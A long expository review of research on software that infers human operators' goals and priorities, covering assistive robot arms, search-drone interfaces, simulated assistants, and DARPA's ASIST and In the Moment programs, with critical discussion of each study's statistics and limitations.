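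Under full autonomy, the system chose the bite. One participant found this the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked direct control above full autonomy, but the difference was not significant. With hindsight optimization, when the camera had located the food slightly wrongly, the software kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

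The two experiments suggest that people will give up control when the task is tiresome enough and the help comes at the hard part. But the experiments differed in other ways, including the joysticks and the participants' experience, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

In a third experiment, people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. One version of the robot chose a box once it was 50% confident about where the person was going, then stopped watching until it had finished. Another kept updating its estimate and could change course. The second version spent significantly less time with its hand within eight centimeters of the person's. Continuing to watch after starting to act is an easy way to protect against a wrong guess, if the machine can still stop or turn around.

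### Changes of mind and simpler controls

Jain and Argall recruited twelve people who had never operated a robot arm. Using a three-axis joystick, they fetched objects, poured, and placed things in a dish rack. In one extra attempt at each task, they changed goal partway through and pressed a button to record when. Four methods inferred their goals:

- An "amnesic" method used only the arm's current distance from each object.
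- A memory-based method scored each object by how much closer the arm had come to it since the start.
- A recursive method used distance, but updated its probabilities step by step and allowed a 10% chance of a new goal at each step.
- A fuller recursive method also used the joystick commands, interpreted with the noisy-choice formula.

The amnesic method usually had low confidence until the arm had almost reached the object. The memory-based method could start helping earliest and did slightly better than the others when the goal stayed the same. But after the goal changed, it often gave the wrong object a high probability because it still counted progress toward the old one. The person had to undo that progress before the new object could become the most probable.

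The experimenters scored such errors by log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true goal. With three objects, software that gives each a probability of one third scores 1.1, while software that gives the true goal only 1% scores 4.6. A confident mistake is therefore penalized about four times as heavily as an even split. The fuller recursive method scored significantly better than the memory-based one after the goal changed.

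People finished faster and switched modes less with help from either recursive method, and they were significantly faster with the fuller method than with the simpler one. However, everyone worked without help first, then with the simpler method, then with the fuller one. Since they were all beginners, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The same twelve people also watched 30 recorded arm movements and named the object they thought the operator wanted. They could answer "not sure", and tended to do so rather than guess wrong. The fuller recursive method was right more often than they were, but their caution is sensible when a wrong guess moves a robot.

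Some operators have much simpler controls than a joystick. People with severe paralysis can use a sip-and-puff device, which they operate by breathing through a tube. It moves the arm in only one dimension at a time and needs six control modes. *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) describes a larger experiment in which half of the 30 participants used this device and the other half used a joystick. Four participants had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Jain fitted β to each person using a practice task with known goals, and reports that this worked better than using values fitted to other people.

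Simpler controls leave the software with less evidence. *Active Intent Disambiguation* (2020) points out that commands in some control modes reveal more about the goal than commands in others. If two cups stand side by side at the same height, moving the arm up or down doesn't show which one the operator wants, but a single movement left or right may. Someone using a sip-and-puff device might spend a long time adjusting the arm's height before giving any useful evidence.

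### Jumps as signs of a new goal

The recursive methods allow for a change of goal at every step, but they don't look for signs of one. Bowman and Zhang (2025) looked for them in sudden starts and stops in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*. They modeled a moving hand as a combination of drift (the steady pull toward a goal), diffusion (constant small wobbling) and occasional jumps.

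To separate the jumps from the wobbling, the software measures the hand's displacement over each short interval and averages its fourth and sixth powers. Writing these averages per unit of time as M₄ and M₆, the estimates are:

variance of jump size = M₆ / (5 × M₄)

jump rate = M₄ / (3 × variance of jump size²)

High powers work because they make the largest movements dominate the sum. If a hand makes 99 movements of one millimeter and one of ten, the long movement accounts for about half of the sum of squares but 99.99% of the sum of sixth powers. The software then treats unusually large movements as possible changes of goal. It can also propose a goal that isn't on its list if the hand settles somewhere new.

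Bowman and Zhang tested this on 600 recorded hand movements, which a camera tracked while 25 operators controlled a robot. In 360 recordings the operator reached for a single object, and in the other 240 picked something up and put it down elsewhere. The software found about 10 jumps per recording in the first task and 17 in the second.

The reaching task had only one goal but still produced 10 jumps, so most jumps must have a cause other than a new goal, such as hesitation or a correction. The extra jumps in the second task may come partly from changes of goal, but they may also come from the longer movement, which gave more chances to jerk. When limited to the two known goals, the software switched between them about 29 times per recording, compared with 12 for a rule that always picked the nearer one. Picking something up and putting it down should require far fewer switches.

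The recordings don't show when operators changed their goals, so it is unknown how many of these switches were correct. The model predicted the hand's next position better than a baseline that used the nearest goal, but it ran on replayed recordings and didn't help anyone steer. For now, a jump seems better suited to lowering the software's confidence in its current goal than to choosing a new one.

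### What gaze adds

People usually look at things before they reach for them, so their eyes might reveal a goal before their hands do. Aronson (2022), in *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control*, recorded people's eyes as they steered a robot arm toward food. They looked at the end of the arm more often than at the food they were after, and some completed the task without ever looking at that food. When a joint of the arm was in an awkward position, they looked at the joint. Software that treated every glance as a sign of the operator's goal would often have picked out something the operator was worried about instead.

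Aronson then compared help based on gaze, on joystick commands, and on both, in a task where people picked up a cup. The joystick prediction became stronger gradually, while the gaze prediction tended to jump from favoring no goal to near certainty. When gaze revealed the goal in the first 20 seconds, people finished sooner than when it did so later or when the software used only the joystick. But gaze didn't reliably reveal the goal that early. People were significantly slower with gaze alone than with the joystick alone or both together, and adding gaze to the joystick gave no overall improvement. The faster finishes with early gaze also come from comparing attempts that differed in when gaze revealed the goal, and an operator who looks straight at the right cup may finish sooner because they have a clearer plan.

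Gaze may add little because joystick commands tend to distinguish between the operator's possible goals when the software needs that information. Aronson proved that they do so if the operator steers nearly optimally. This no longer holds when simple controls prevent her from steering in the best direction, so gaze should be most useful with devices like sip-and-puff.

### Turning a few marks on a map into values

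Someone directing a search drone over a mountain range is choosing among thousands of places, and which places matter depends on facts that only she may know. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, built an interface called RINAO that infers how much she values each place from three kinds of input:

- points on the map to visit or avoid
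- priorities, such as trails or streams
- areas she sketches, with statements such as "Go north of the field" or "Don't go inside the valley"

The software divides the map into cells and describes each by how close it is to roads, trails, buildings, streams, lakes and tree cover. Closeness is exp(−distance / cell size), so with 100-meter cells it is 1 on a trail and 0.37 at 100 meters away. Each statement about a sketched area adds another feature, such as how well the cell fits "north of the field". The value of a cell is then a weighted sum:

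value = sum over features of (weight × how strongly the cell has that feature)

Suppose trails have a weight of 2 and streams −1. A cell on a trail and 100 meters from a stream is worth 2 − 0.37 = 1.63. The noisy-choice formula gives an 84% chance that the operator would mark it as a place to visit rather than avoid. RINAO assumes that she marks the opposite of what she means 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to 77%. This assumption keeps the probability between 10% and 90%, so a single misplaced point can't change the odds between two explanations by more than a factor of nine.

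The software infers the weights by starting with a prior and finding the values that best fit the marks. Map features start with an average weight of 0 and high uncertainty, sketched statements start at 1.5, and anything she makes a priority starts at 6. One tap on "trails" can therefore replace many points along trails. The software then displays the value of every cell on her map, where she can spot mistakes and add more input.

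Ten public-safety experts with a median of 13.5 years' experience tried RINAO on a realistic case of a backpacker missing in about 39 square kilometers of Colorado wilderness. They also drew flight paths for a standard inverse reinforcement learning method. Both methods had the sketches and statements, so the comparison was between learning from points and learning from flight paths.

| Measure | RINAO | Inverse reinforcement learning |
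|---|---|---|
| Match with the features the expert listed unprompted (1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Match with the expert's ranking of given features (1 is perfect) | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Agreement with the expert's choices between pairs of flight paths | 57% | 49% |
| Score of the expert's own best path, relative to the software's | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Error in rating 21 places (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 |
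| Computing time | 1.7 seconds | 14 seconds |

RINAO needed about 1.6% as many points as the flight paths contained to reach about the same accuracy, but that accuracy was modest. The experts considered peaks and ridges, which weren't among the software's features. The differences in ranking, paired choices and best paths weren't statistically significant.

RINAO's clearest advantage was in rating places, but the error measure is hard to interpret. It divides each squared error by the method's uncertainty, so a method can lower its measured error by being less certain, without rating any place more accurately. Ray and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to differences in how the methods treat uncertainty.

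People used the interface in different ways. One person gave a single statement, two priorities and six points, while another gave nine statements, ten priorities and 190 points. To send the drone to the southern valley, some told it to go there, while others told it not to enter the northern valley or marked that valley as a no-fly zone. One expert revised the input 17 times. The display let the operator check the inference before the drone moved.

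### What hurry does to a signal

RINAO's speed matters to someone who keeps revising, because saving 12 seconds on each of 17 revisions would add up to about three and a half minutes. This is computing time, not the time people took to decide what to mark. The experts could continue until they were satisfied, and no aircraft was waiting, so the experiment doesn't test how good their input would be in a hurry.

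Psychologists have a standard model of quick choices that helps here, called the drift-diffusion model. It applies Bowman and Zhang's drift and wobble to a decision instead of a hand. Evidence for one option or the other builds up in the person's mind until it reaches a threshold, and then she chooses. Let v be the strength of her preference, which sets the drift, and a the threshold, which represents her caution. If the wobble has a standard size and she starts out neutral, then:

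P(she picks the option she prefers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first line is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with rationality parameter β = 2a if v measures the difference in value. Someone in a hurry lowers her threshold a, and halving it halves β. This is one reason a β estimated in a quiet training session may be too high for an emergency, as noted earlier.

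The second formula shows what response time can add:

| Operator | v | a | Picks the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, weak preference | 0.2 | 1.5 | 65% | 2.2 seconds |
| Calm, strong preference | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.4 seconds |
| Calm, very strong preference | 2 | 1.5 | 99.8% | 0.7 seconds |
| Hurried, weak preference | 0.2 | 0.75 | 57% | 0.6 seconds |

Strong and very strong preferences lead to nearly the same choices, so software would need many choices to tell them apart. But the response times differ by a factor of almost two. Response time is therefore most useful when the choices are nearly always the same.

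Response time is also easy to misread. The hurried operator with a weak preference answers faster than the calm one with a very strong preference. Software that assumes the hurried operator is calm would treat her quick answer as nearly certain, when it is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Software may also mistake a slow answer for a weak preference when the operator is just listening to the radio.

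Software can separate preference from caution if it has enough repeated choices, because the two formulas together determine both v and a. This works only if v and a stay constant while the software collects the choices. It can't tell from a single quick answer during a flood whether the operator has a firm preference or made a rushed guess, so it should probably ignore the answer's speed unless it has other evidence of how busy she is.

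### Assistants in simulated worlds

Simulated worlds allow larger tasks, and mistakes in them do no damage. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS, which infers an operator's goal from her words and actions. CLIPS models her as having a joint plan in mind and describing part of it to her assistant. It computes such a plan for each possible goal, and a language model estimates how likely her instruction would be if she had that plan.

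Suppose an operator might want a blue, yellow or green gem, and her steps so far are twice as likely if she wants the blue one. She then asks for the red key, which would be useful for blue or green but hardly ever for yellow:

| Gem | Probability of her steps | Probability of her words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Yellow | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 3% |
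| Green | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 32% |

Her steps alone would give blue a probability of 50%, and her words alone would make blue and green equally likely. CLIPS then acts to minimize the expected cost of reaching her goal, as hindsight optimization does. In the keys-and-gems puzzle and a simulated household, it was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a version that followed instructions literally, and inverse planning from words or actions alone. Its inferences were also close to those of human raters.

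CLIPS needs a list of goals, but AssistanceZero (Laidlaw et al., 2025) handles a task with far too many to list. In the block-building game Minecraft, a person builds a house and the assistant helps without being given the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, but most are random heaps that no one would build, so a few walls can reveal a lot about the rest of the house.

AssistanceZero treats helping a person build with blocks as an assistance game and adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network predicts what the person will do next and how much reward each of the assistant's moves is likely to earn. The search uses these predictions to compare sequences of moves while the person's plan is still uncertain. AssistanceZero did better than assistants trained by standard reinforcement learning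 or by imitating people, and in a study with human players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. But a misplaced block is easy to remove, so the assistant can act on guesses that would be too risky for a drone carrying a life raft.

### Robots that get people to reveal their goals

Unlike hindsight optimization, some methods seek out information. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot creates situations, called critical decision points, in which the person's next action will reveal the goal.

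To find actions that will help reveal the person's goal, the robot predicts how likely the person would be to take each possible next action under each goal. It then adds up the differences between these predictions for every pair of goals. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins would both mix batter, so watching them mix it doesn't show which they are making. If the robot mixes the batter itself, the person will probably reach for either a frying pan or a muffin tin next. Suppose a pancake maker would reach for the pan 90% of the time and a muffin maker 10% of the time. Seeing the person reach for the pan would then multiply the odds that they are making pancakes by nine.

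A planner looks several moves ahead and weighs information about the person's goal against progress on the task, because a robot that only seeks information may do things that don't help. Ghose and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task with up to 30 meals and on a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and with real robots. The method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with, including one that only maximized information.

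A drone could do something similar with almost no downside. In the earlier example, flying forward from the hill was equally good for North and Bridge, and it would have brought the drone to a place where the operator's next nudge had to favor one of them. The drone can learn which one she wants this way without interrupting her with a question, but only if she is watching and knows the drone is waiting for her choice.

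The hide-and-seek results also show that people don't have to cooperate for this to work. The robot's opponent was trying not to be caught, but the robot caught them sooner when it steered them toward critical decision points. An adversary could try the same thing on a drone's operator to find out what she is planning.

### Short tasks with known goals

Most of these experiments gave the software a list of goals that included the right answer. Jain and Argall's arm movements involved two to four objects, so a random guess would have been right 25–50% of the time. Ghose and colleagues' robot was given all the possible meals, and the method assumes that nobody changes their mind partway through. These results measure how well software chooses between known goals, but they provide little evidence about whether it would detect that an operator wanted something not on the list, which is when a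 confident guess does the most harm.

Mistakes also had minor consequences. In Javdani and colleagues' grasping experiment, a participant who knocked an object over repeated the attempt, and the analysis left out the failed one. This is reasonable for comparing speed, but it excludes the failures, which would matter most outside a laboratory. If a method saves ten seconds on each successful attempt and causes one extra failure in 50, it saves time overall as long as each extra failure wastes less than about eight minutes. Knocking over a cup wastes less time than that, but losing a drone is far worse than an eight-minute delay.

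The operators also had no other tasks. Unlike someone who checks on her drone every eight minutes, they held the joystick throughout, so the software received new evidence almost continuously and they could correct a wrong movement at once. Nobody jammed the link or sent forged commands.

Finally, the sessions were too short to show how people and machines adapt to each other. One participant in the grasping experiment disliked hindsight optimization at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. With months of practice, more people might learn to steer with a few well-chosen nudges, as some already did. They might also stop watching closely because the software is usually right, and so object more slowly when it is wrong.

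## Experiments with teams and with triage decisions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programs, both larger than the joystick experiments, on software that infers what people under pressure know, want or would decide. Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), which began in 2019, put three-person rescue teams in a video game and tested whether software could infer enough about them to advise them. In the Moment, announced in 2022, tests whether software can learn a medic's priorities from a limited set of choices and then decide as that medic would.

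### Watching one player, then three

ASIST's developers wanted to give software an artificial theory of mind, a model of what people believe, want and intend that helps predict their actions. The experiments took place in Minecraft.

In the first study, by Huang et al. (2023), 57 people each played three ten-minute missions alone, searching a damaged building for casualties. Green casualties were worth 10 points and took 7.5 seconds to rescue. Yellow ones were worth 30 points, took 15 seconds, and died five minutes into the mission. Some players learned beforehand that yellow casualties were worth more, some also learned what a detector's beeps meant, and the rest learned neither.

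Three software agents and three human observers tried to infer which training each player had received, where a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being correct. They also predicted whether the player would next rescue the casualty in view.

| | Inferring the training | Predicting the next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers (average) | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Agent 3 | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| Agent 6 | 64% | 76% |
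| Agent 7 | 80% | 96% |

The observers may have done worse partly because they listened to the players. During pauses, the experimenters asked players which color of casualty they would rescue next, and the observers could hear the answers. One player said yellow, because those casualties would soon die, and then rescued a green one. Some players explained afterward that a casualty they passed would be hard to find again. Huang et al. suggest that the agents did better because they relied mainly on what players did.

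The player who said yellow was probably honest and hadn't thought to mention an exception. A drone operator can also leave exceptions out of her stated goal, so software shouldn't assume she has made a mistake or changed her mind whenever her actions depart from what she said.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the observers because they couldn't replay the video, and a casualty they overlooked counted as a wrong prediction. The agents' accuracy figures came from the teams that built them, and only three of the six agents in the program attempted both tasks.

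The second study was a stricter test. In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) had 64 teams of three play two 15-minute missions each. Players could be searchers, medics or engineers, and all three players were needed to wake a critically injured casualty. Each player's map showed casualties and rubble in a different part of the building. Freeman and colleagues report that ASIST by then involved 320 people from 31 organizations.

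Players could also leave numbered blocks as signals. For two of the players, block 1 meant no casualty and block 2 meant an ordinary one. The third player had a legend with these meanings swapped. Suppose Red leaves a block 1 outside an empty room. Blue, who has the swapped legend, will think an ordinary casualty is inside and may well go in. Software that tracks only where the casualties are would predict that Blue will walk past.

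Six agents and two or three human observers judged 24 missions that the developers hadn't been able to use for training. They predicted the team's final score and whether the player with the swapped legend would enter a marked room. They also inferred who had which map and who had the swapped legend. A random guess would be right one time in six for the maps and one time in three for the legends.

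The human observers did better than every agent on all four measures. On average, the humans scored 0.47 above guessing and the agents 0.35, about three quarters as much. These averages combine percentages of correct answers with an error measure for the predicted scores, so the gap is not a 12-percentage-point difference in accuracy. The agents beat guessing in nearly all cases, and none was consistently the best. The agents were furthest behind people on the two judgments that involved the swapped legend, which required reasoning about a false belief.

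The agents got better at predicting the final score and identifying the swapped legend as a mission went on. Predicting the score gets easier anyway, because a team with one minute left can't win many more points. The agents didn't reliably improve at inferring who had which map, apparently because players often ignored their maps. Software can't infer a belief from behavior that the belief doesn't affect. For example, if a drone operator wrongly thinks her drone's battery is full, her commands may look normal until the drone needs to turn back.

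It isn't clear why the agents beat people in the first study and lost to them in the second, but the change could be due to either the task or the way the agents were tested. The second study involved teams and false beliefs, and the human observers could hear teammates talking, while the agents worked mostly from the game's record of events. The evaluators also tested the agents on missions they had held back, instead of relying on the developers' accuracy figures.

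### Advice that didn't raise scores

In the third study, the agents used their inferences to give advice. Each team had one of six software agents, a human advisor, or no advisor. The agents followed everything the players did and sent text messages to one, two or all three of them, but had no information about where undiscovered casualties were.

In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (2023), Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues report that even the human advisor made no significant difference to scores compared with having no advisor. They built one of the six agents, and report that its 13 teams had the lowest scores of all. Those teams had generally done worse on tests of gaming skill before the missions. The agent also sent the fewest messages of any advisor and modeled only qualities such as coordination and motivation, not the task itself.

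The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its 111 teams were split into eight groups of about 14. Scores averaged roughly 550 points and typically varied by around 150. If an advisor had added 100 points, nearly a fifth of the average score, the study would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

In a later analysis, *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) sorted the teams' transcripts into eight groups by topic. The average score was 635 in the best group and 421 in the worst. With only the first 10% of a transcript, the method predicted the whole transcript's group 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always choosing the largest group. With half the transcript, it was right 90% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the method had already seen half of what it was classifying.

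All six software advisors significantly changed how teams moved between these ways of talking. The human advisor didn't, although a larger sample might show a difference. Teams with no advisor spent the most time in the three best groups, which at first suggests that advice made teams worse.

Jalal-Kamali and colleagues think the unadvised teams were stronger to begin with. Of those teams' 28 missions, 16 fell in the best three groups and none in the worst. But this measure of strength is based on talk during the missions, and the software advisors may have made good teams talk like weak ones. The gaming-skill tests are better evidence that the teams were unequal from the start, because players took them before receiving any advice, but Pynadath and colleagues report the difference in skill only for the teams that worked with their own agent.

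That agent also did best in the later analysis. When teams changed their way of talking after its messages, moves to a better group exceeded moves to a worse one by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points for the human advisor. However, teams that start out weak have more room to improve, and Pynadath and Gurney worked on both the agent and the analysis.

### Correct inferences that players didn't need

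An agent can correctly infer what a player needs and still not help, because the player may already know what the agent tells them. Suppose a useful message earns a team 10 points, and every message takes up attention worth 2 points. If the agent is right 80% of the time, but only 20% of its correct messages contain anything new, a message earns 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 points on average, for a net loss of 0.4. An agent that was always right would only break even if still only 20% of its messages contained anything new. If the agent stayed at 80% accuracy but 40% of its correct messages contained something new, the average net gain would be 1.2 points per message.

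The messages in the third study fit this pattern fairly well. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) compared the kinds of messages teams received with their scores on the second mission. A companion paper, *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), covers messages to players about what they or a teammate seemed to think or need.

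| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as how many casualties were ready to move | 3% | 0.32 |
| Mission status, such as the time left | 7% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | 30% | −0.24 |
| What a player seemed to think or need | 14% | −0.29 for the number of messages, −0.08 for their share |

In one mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. It also praised the team 11 times for adapting its behavior, so one of these two messages arrived about every 18 seconds. This may well have distracted people.

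The last row matters most for intent inference, because its messages state what the agent inferred. One told Blue, "it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim". As Williams and colleagues point out, Blue may already have known that. Another message told a player that a nearby casualty was ready to move and was visible on the map. The agent had to work out what the player needed in both cases, but the second message also gave the player a fact to act on. Software may do better to use what it infers about a person to choose which facts to give them, without reporting the inference itself.

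These correlations don't show that the messages caused the scores. When a team is struggling, an agent has more reasons to say that someone needs help, so poor performance could have caused the messages. The weak correlation with the share of such messages is another reason for caution. Even the strongest correlation in the table, 0.32, accounts for only about 10% of the variation in scores.

In *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) analyzed 2,067 messages from 232 missions, one agent at a time, to avoid confusing a kind of message with the agent that sent it most. For one agent, scores were higher when a larger share of its messages gave information (correlation 0.54) and a smaller share gave encouragement (−0.56). These may be largely the same finding, because a larger share of one kind of message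 leaves less room for the other. Bendell and colleagues tested many combinations with only about 14 teams per agent, and they warn that some results may be false positives.

In the study, when one agent devoted more of its messages to using marker blocks, players placed fewer of them. The reminders may have annoyed people, but more likely the agent sent them to teams that weren't using the blocks. Anyone can look into these explanations, because the ASU Library Research Data Repository holds the data from this study and the ones before and after it.

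Comparing the same team before and after a message helps, but it can overstate the message's effect. Pynadath and colleagues' agent sometimes pointed out that a player hadn't responded to teammates' requests. Ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of the 18 missions where it sent this message. The agent sent it when ignored requests had become frequent, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. A similar message suggesting that someone help a player with many unanswered requests was followed by an improvement in only 2 of 20 missions. The number of unanswered requests had almost no relation to the final score, so the agent may have detected a real pattern that didn't matter to the team.

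Players' opinions aren't a good substitute for measuring the effect of advice. In ASIST's fourth study, teams disposed of bombs with help from one of two software advisors. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyzed 1,095 completed missions by teams drawn from 276 people, one of whom took part 131 times. Teams with higher scores rated their own teamwork more highly, but they didn't rate their advisor significantly differently from other teams. Teams with more gaming skill or better social skills tended to rate their advisors more highly.

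Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that helped run the evaluation of ASIST, says in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* that software's ability to supply the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". The program finished before today's language models existed. A current model would probably write better messages than "Do your best teamwork", but it would still have to judge whether a player who was busy rescuing someone needed a message at all.

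### Learning a medic's priorities

In the Moment deals with decisions on which competent people disagree. For example, a medic may have to choose which of two patients to treat first when their wounds are equally bad but one of them caused the explosion that injured them. Her medical training doesn't settle the choice.

The program describes people by their key decision-making attributes. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* defines these as the factors other than competence and expertise that shape an expert's decision in a difficult case. Examples include the expert's values, how much information they need before deciding, and how they handle uncertainty. DARPA hypothesizes that people will be more willing to delegate decisions to software that matches them on these attributes.

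The program's evaluation team used four attributes for triage, according to McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How much a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | How much a medic favors patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
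| Personal safety | How much a medic puts their own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | How much a medic looks for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found |

Researchers estimate these attributes from the medic's choices in simulated dilemmas. A few dilemmas give only a rough estimate. If a medic favors the blameless patient in six of eight similar cases, her long-run rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 93%.

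Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how one of the program's contractors steers a language model to match a medic. Guided by a few worked examples from military triage, the model rates how strongly each available option reflects each attribute and writes out its reasons. A simple formula, rather than the model, then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's attributes.

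Suppose a careless driver has crashed a truck. The driver belongs to the medic's unit, and the injured passenger comes from another unit. The language model rates treating the driver first at 0.1 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus, and treating the passenger first at 0.9 and 0.1. With ordinary straight-line distance, the results would be:

| Medic's attributes (merit, affiliation) | Distance to "driver first" | Distance to "passenger first" | Software's choice |
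|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.22 | Passenger |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.92 | Driver |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 | A tie, so any small rating error decides |

This method is easy to inspect, because someone who disagrees with a choice can check the ratings and the medic's attributes. But in its simplest form, it can't distinguish a medic who ignores blame from one who prefers to treat the guilty. Suppose the driver has a broken finger and the passenger is bleeding badly. A medic with a merit focus of 0.1 doesn't care who caused the crash, so she would treat the passenger first. But if merit focus is the only attribute in the formula, the software chooses the driver, because the rating for "driver first" is closer to 0.1. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to each decision, which may help in such cases.

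### Alignment, trust and delegation

The first phase of In the Moment covered battlefield triage, and the second, which began in April 2025, added cybersecurity. Kitware, a contractor on the program, claims that in the first phase its own software matched people on several attributes, did better than unsteered models and earned higher trust ratings, but its account gives no effect sizes.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. Two of the eight authors work for Kitware, so the evaluation team isn't fully separate from the contractors. The team measured each participant's attributes and selected two targets for the software, the one that matched that person best and the one that matched least. The participant then reviewed decisions from an aligned version, a misaligned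 version and an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

The alignment score measures how closely the software's decisions match the participant's own choices in the assessment. The steered software scored significantly higher than the baseline on each of the four attributes, on several pairs, and on combinations of all four taken from real participants. The results were similar with different language models. This shows that the steering works, but not that the attributes capture most of what a medic cares about, because the study used the same attributes to steer the software and to score it.

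People did trust better-aligned software more, but the relationship was fairly weak:

| Test | Participants | Ratings or choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, one attribute | 63 | 189 | Correlation with alignment of 0.22 |
| Trust, several attributes | 64 | 256 | Correlation with alignment of 0.23 |
| Delegation, several attributes | 64 | 256 | Odds ratio of 2.75 for each unit of alignment |

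A correlation of 0.23 means alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. With an odds ratio of 2.75, someone who was equally likely to choose either of two decision-makers would choose the better-aligned one 73% of the time if its alignment score rose by one unit.

When participants had to delegate to either the aligned software or the baseline, they chose the aligned software 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the program's target for its second phase is also 85%, up from 60%. The participants' strong preference is compatible with the weak correlation. Someone who trusts the aligned software only slightly more than the baseline will still choose it nearly every time, while most of the differences in trust ratings come from other things, such as how trusting people are in general.

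Participants also had to pick one of the two programs, even if they would rather have trusted neither, and couldn't keep the decision for themselves or hand it to a colleague. The 85% therefore shows which program they preferred, but is little evidence of whether they would delegate decisions about a real patient to either.

### Copying errors along with priorities

One objection is that software matched to a person will copy that person's mistakes. A machine trained by someone who misjudges burns will misjudge them too, and can repeat the error with hundreds of patients.

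DARPA addresses this by limiting the program to difficult decisions that have no clear right or wrong answer and on which experts disagree. Its definition of an attribute also excludes competence. If no answer is agreed to be right, matching one expert rather than another isn't copying an error. Kitware's method also offers some protection against random slips, because it follows a medic's overall tendency rather than each choice. If she treats the wrong patient once because she is tired, her estimated attributes hardly change.

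The answer is weaker for consistent errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, described earlier, shows that behavior alone can't separate what people want from their systematic mistakes, and at least two of the four attributes seem to combine the two. A medic may keep searching for new casualties because she cares a lot about people nobody has found yet, or because she overestimates how many there are. Suppose finding another casualty is worth 10 points and staying with the current patient is worth 3. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of finding someone, she values searching at 5 points, so she searches. But if the real chance is 10%, searching is worth only 1 point and she should stay.

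Software that records her as someone who likes to search will copy the overestimate. It would be better to record how she values the two outcomes and estimate the chances separately, from reports and maps. The same applies to personal safety, since someone who hangs back may value their own life highly or overestimate the danger.

Experts can also disagree because some of them are wrong. Many people would call favoring one's own unit a bias, though some would call it loyalty. The program can measure this tendency whichever it is, but whoever deploys the software has to decide whether the software should act on it. Trust ratings can't settle that question, because a medic who favors their own unit will probably trust software that does the same.

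There is also no standard set of attributes to match, according to DARPA, which has asked outside researchers to look for attributes that predict trust.

### British medics and decisions by an unnamed colleague

In October 2025, British military medics took part in similar trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran them with DARPA, using In the Moment's equipment and methods. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists the factors studied as merit focus, affiliation focus, and the length and quality of life a patient could expect. Of these, only merit and affiliation are among the four American attributes.

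The medics worked through scenarios first on a desktop computer, to measure their attributes, and then in virtual reality. They reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterward that the "medic" was an AI. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, doesn't include the number of participants or any results.

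Hiding the AI is a sensible way to test whether shared priorities matter, because opinions about machines would otherwise affect the answers. But the trials therefore test trust in a like-minded human colleague. Someone may trust a stranger who decides as they would and still refuse to leave the same decisions to software, perhaps because a human medic can notice that a patient has stopped breathing or be held responsible for a death. Telling only some of the medics that they are dealing with AI would show how much that knowledge changes their trust.

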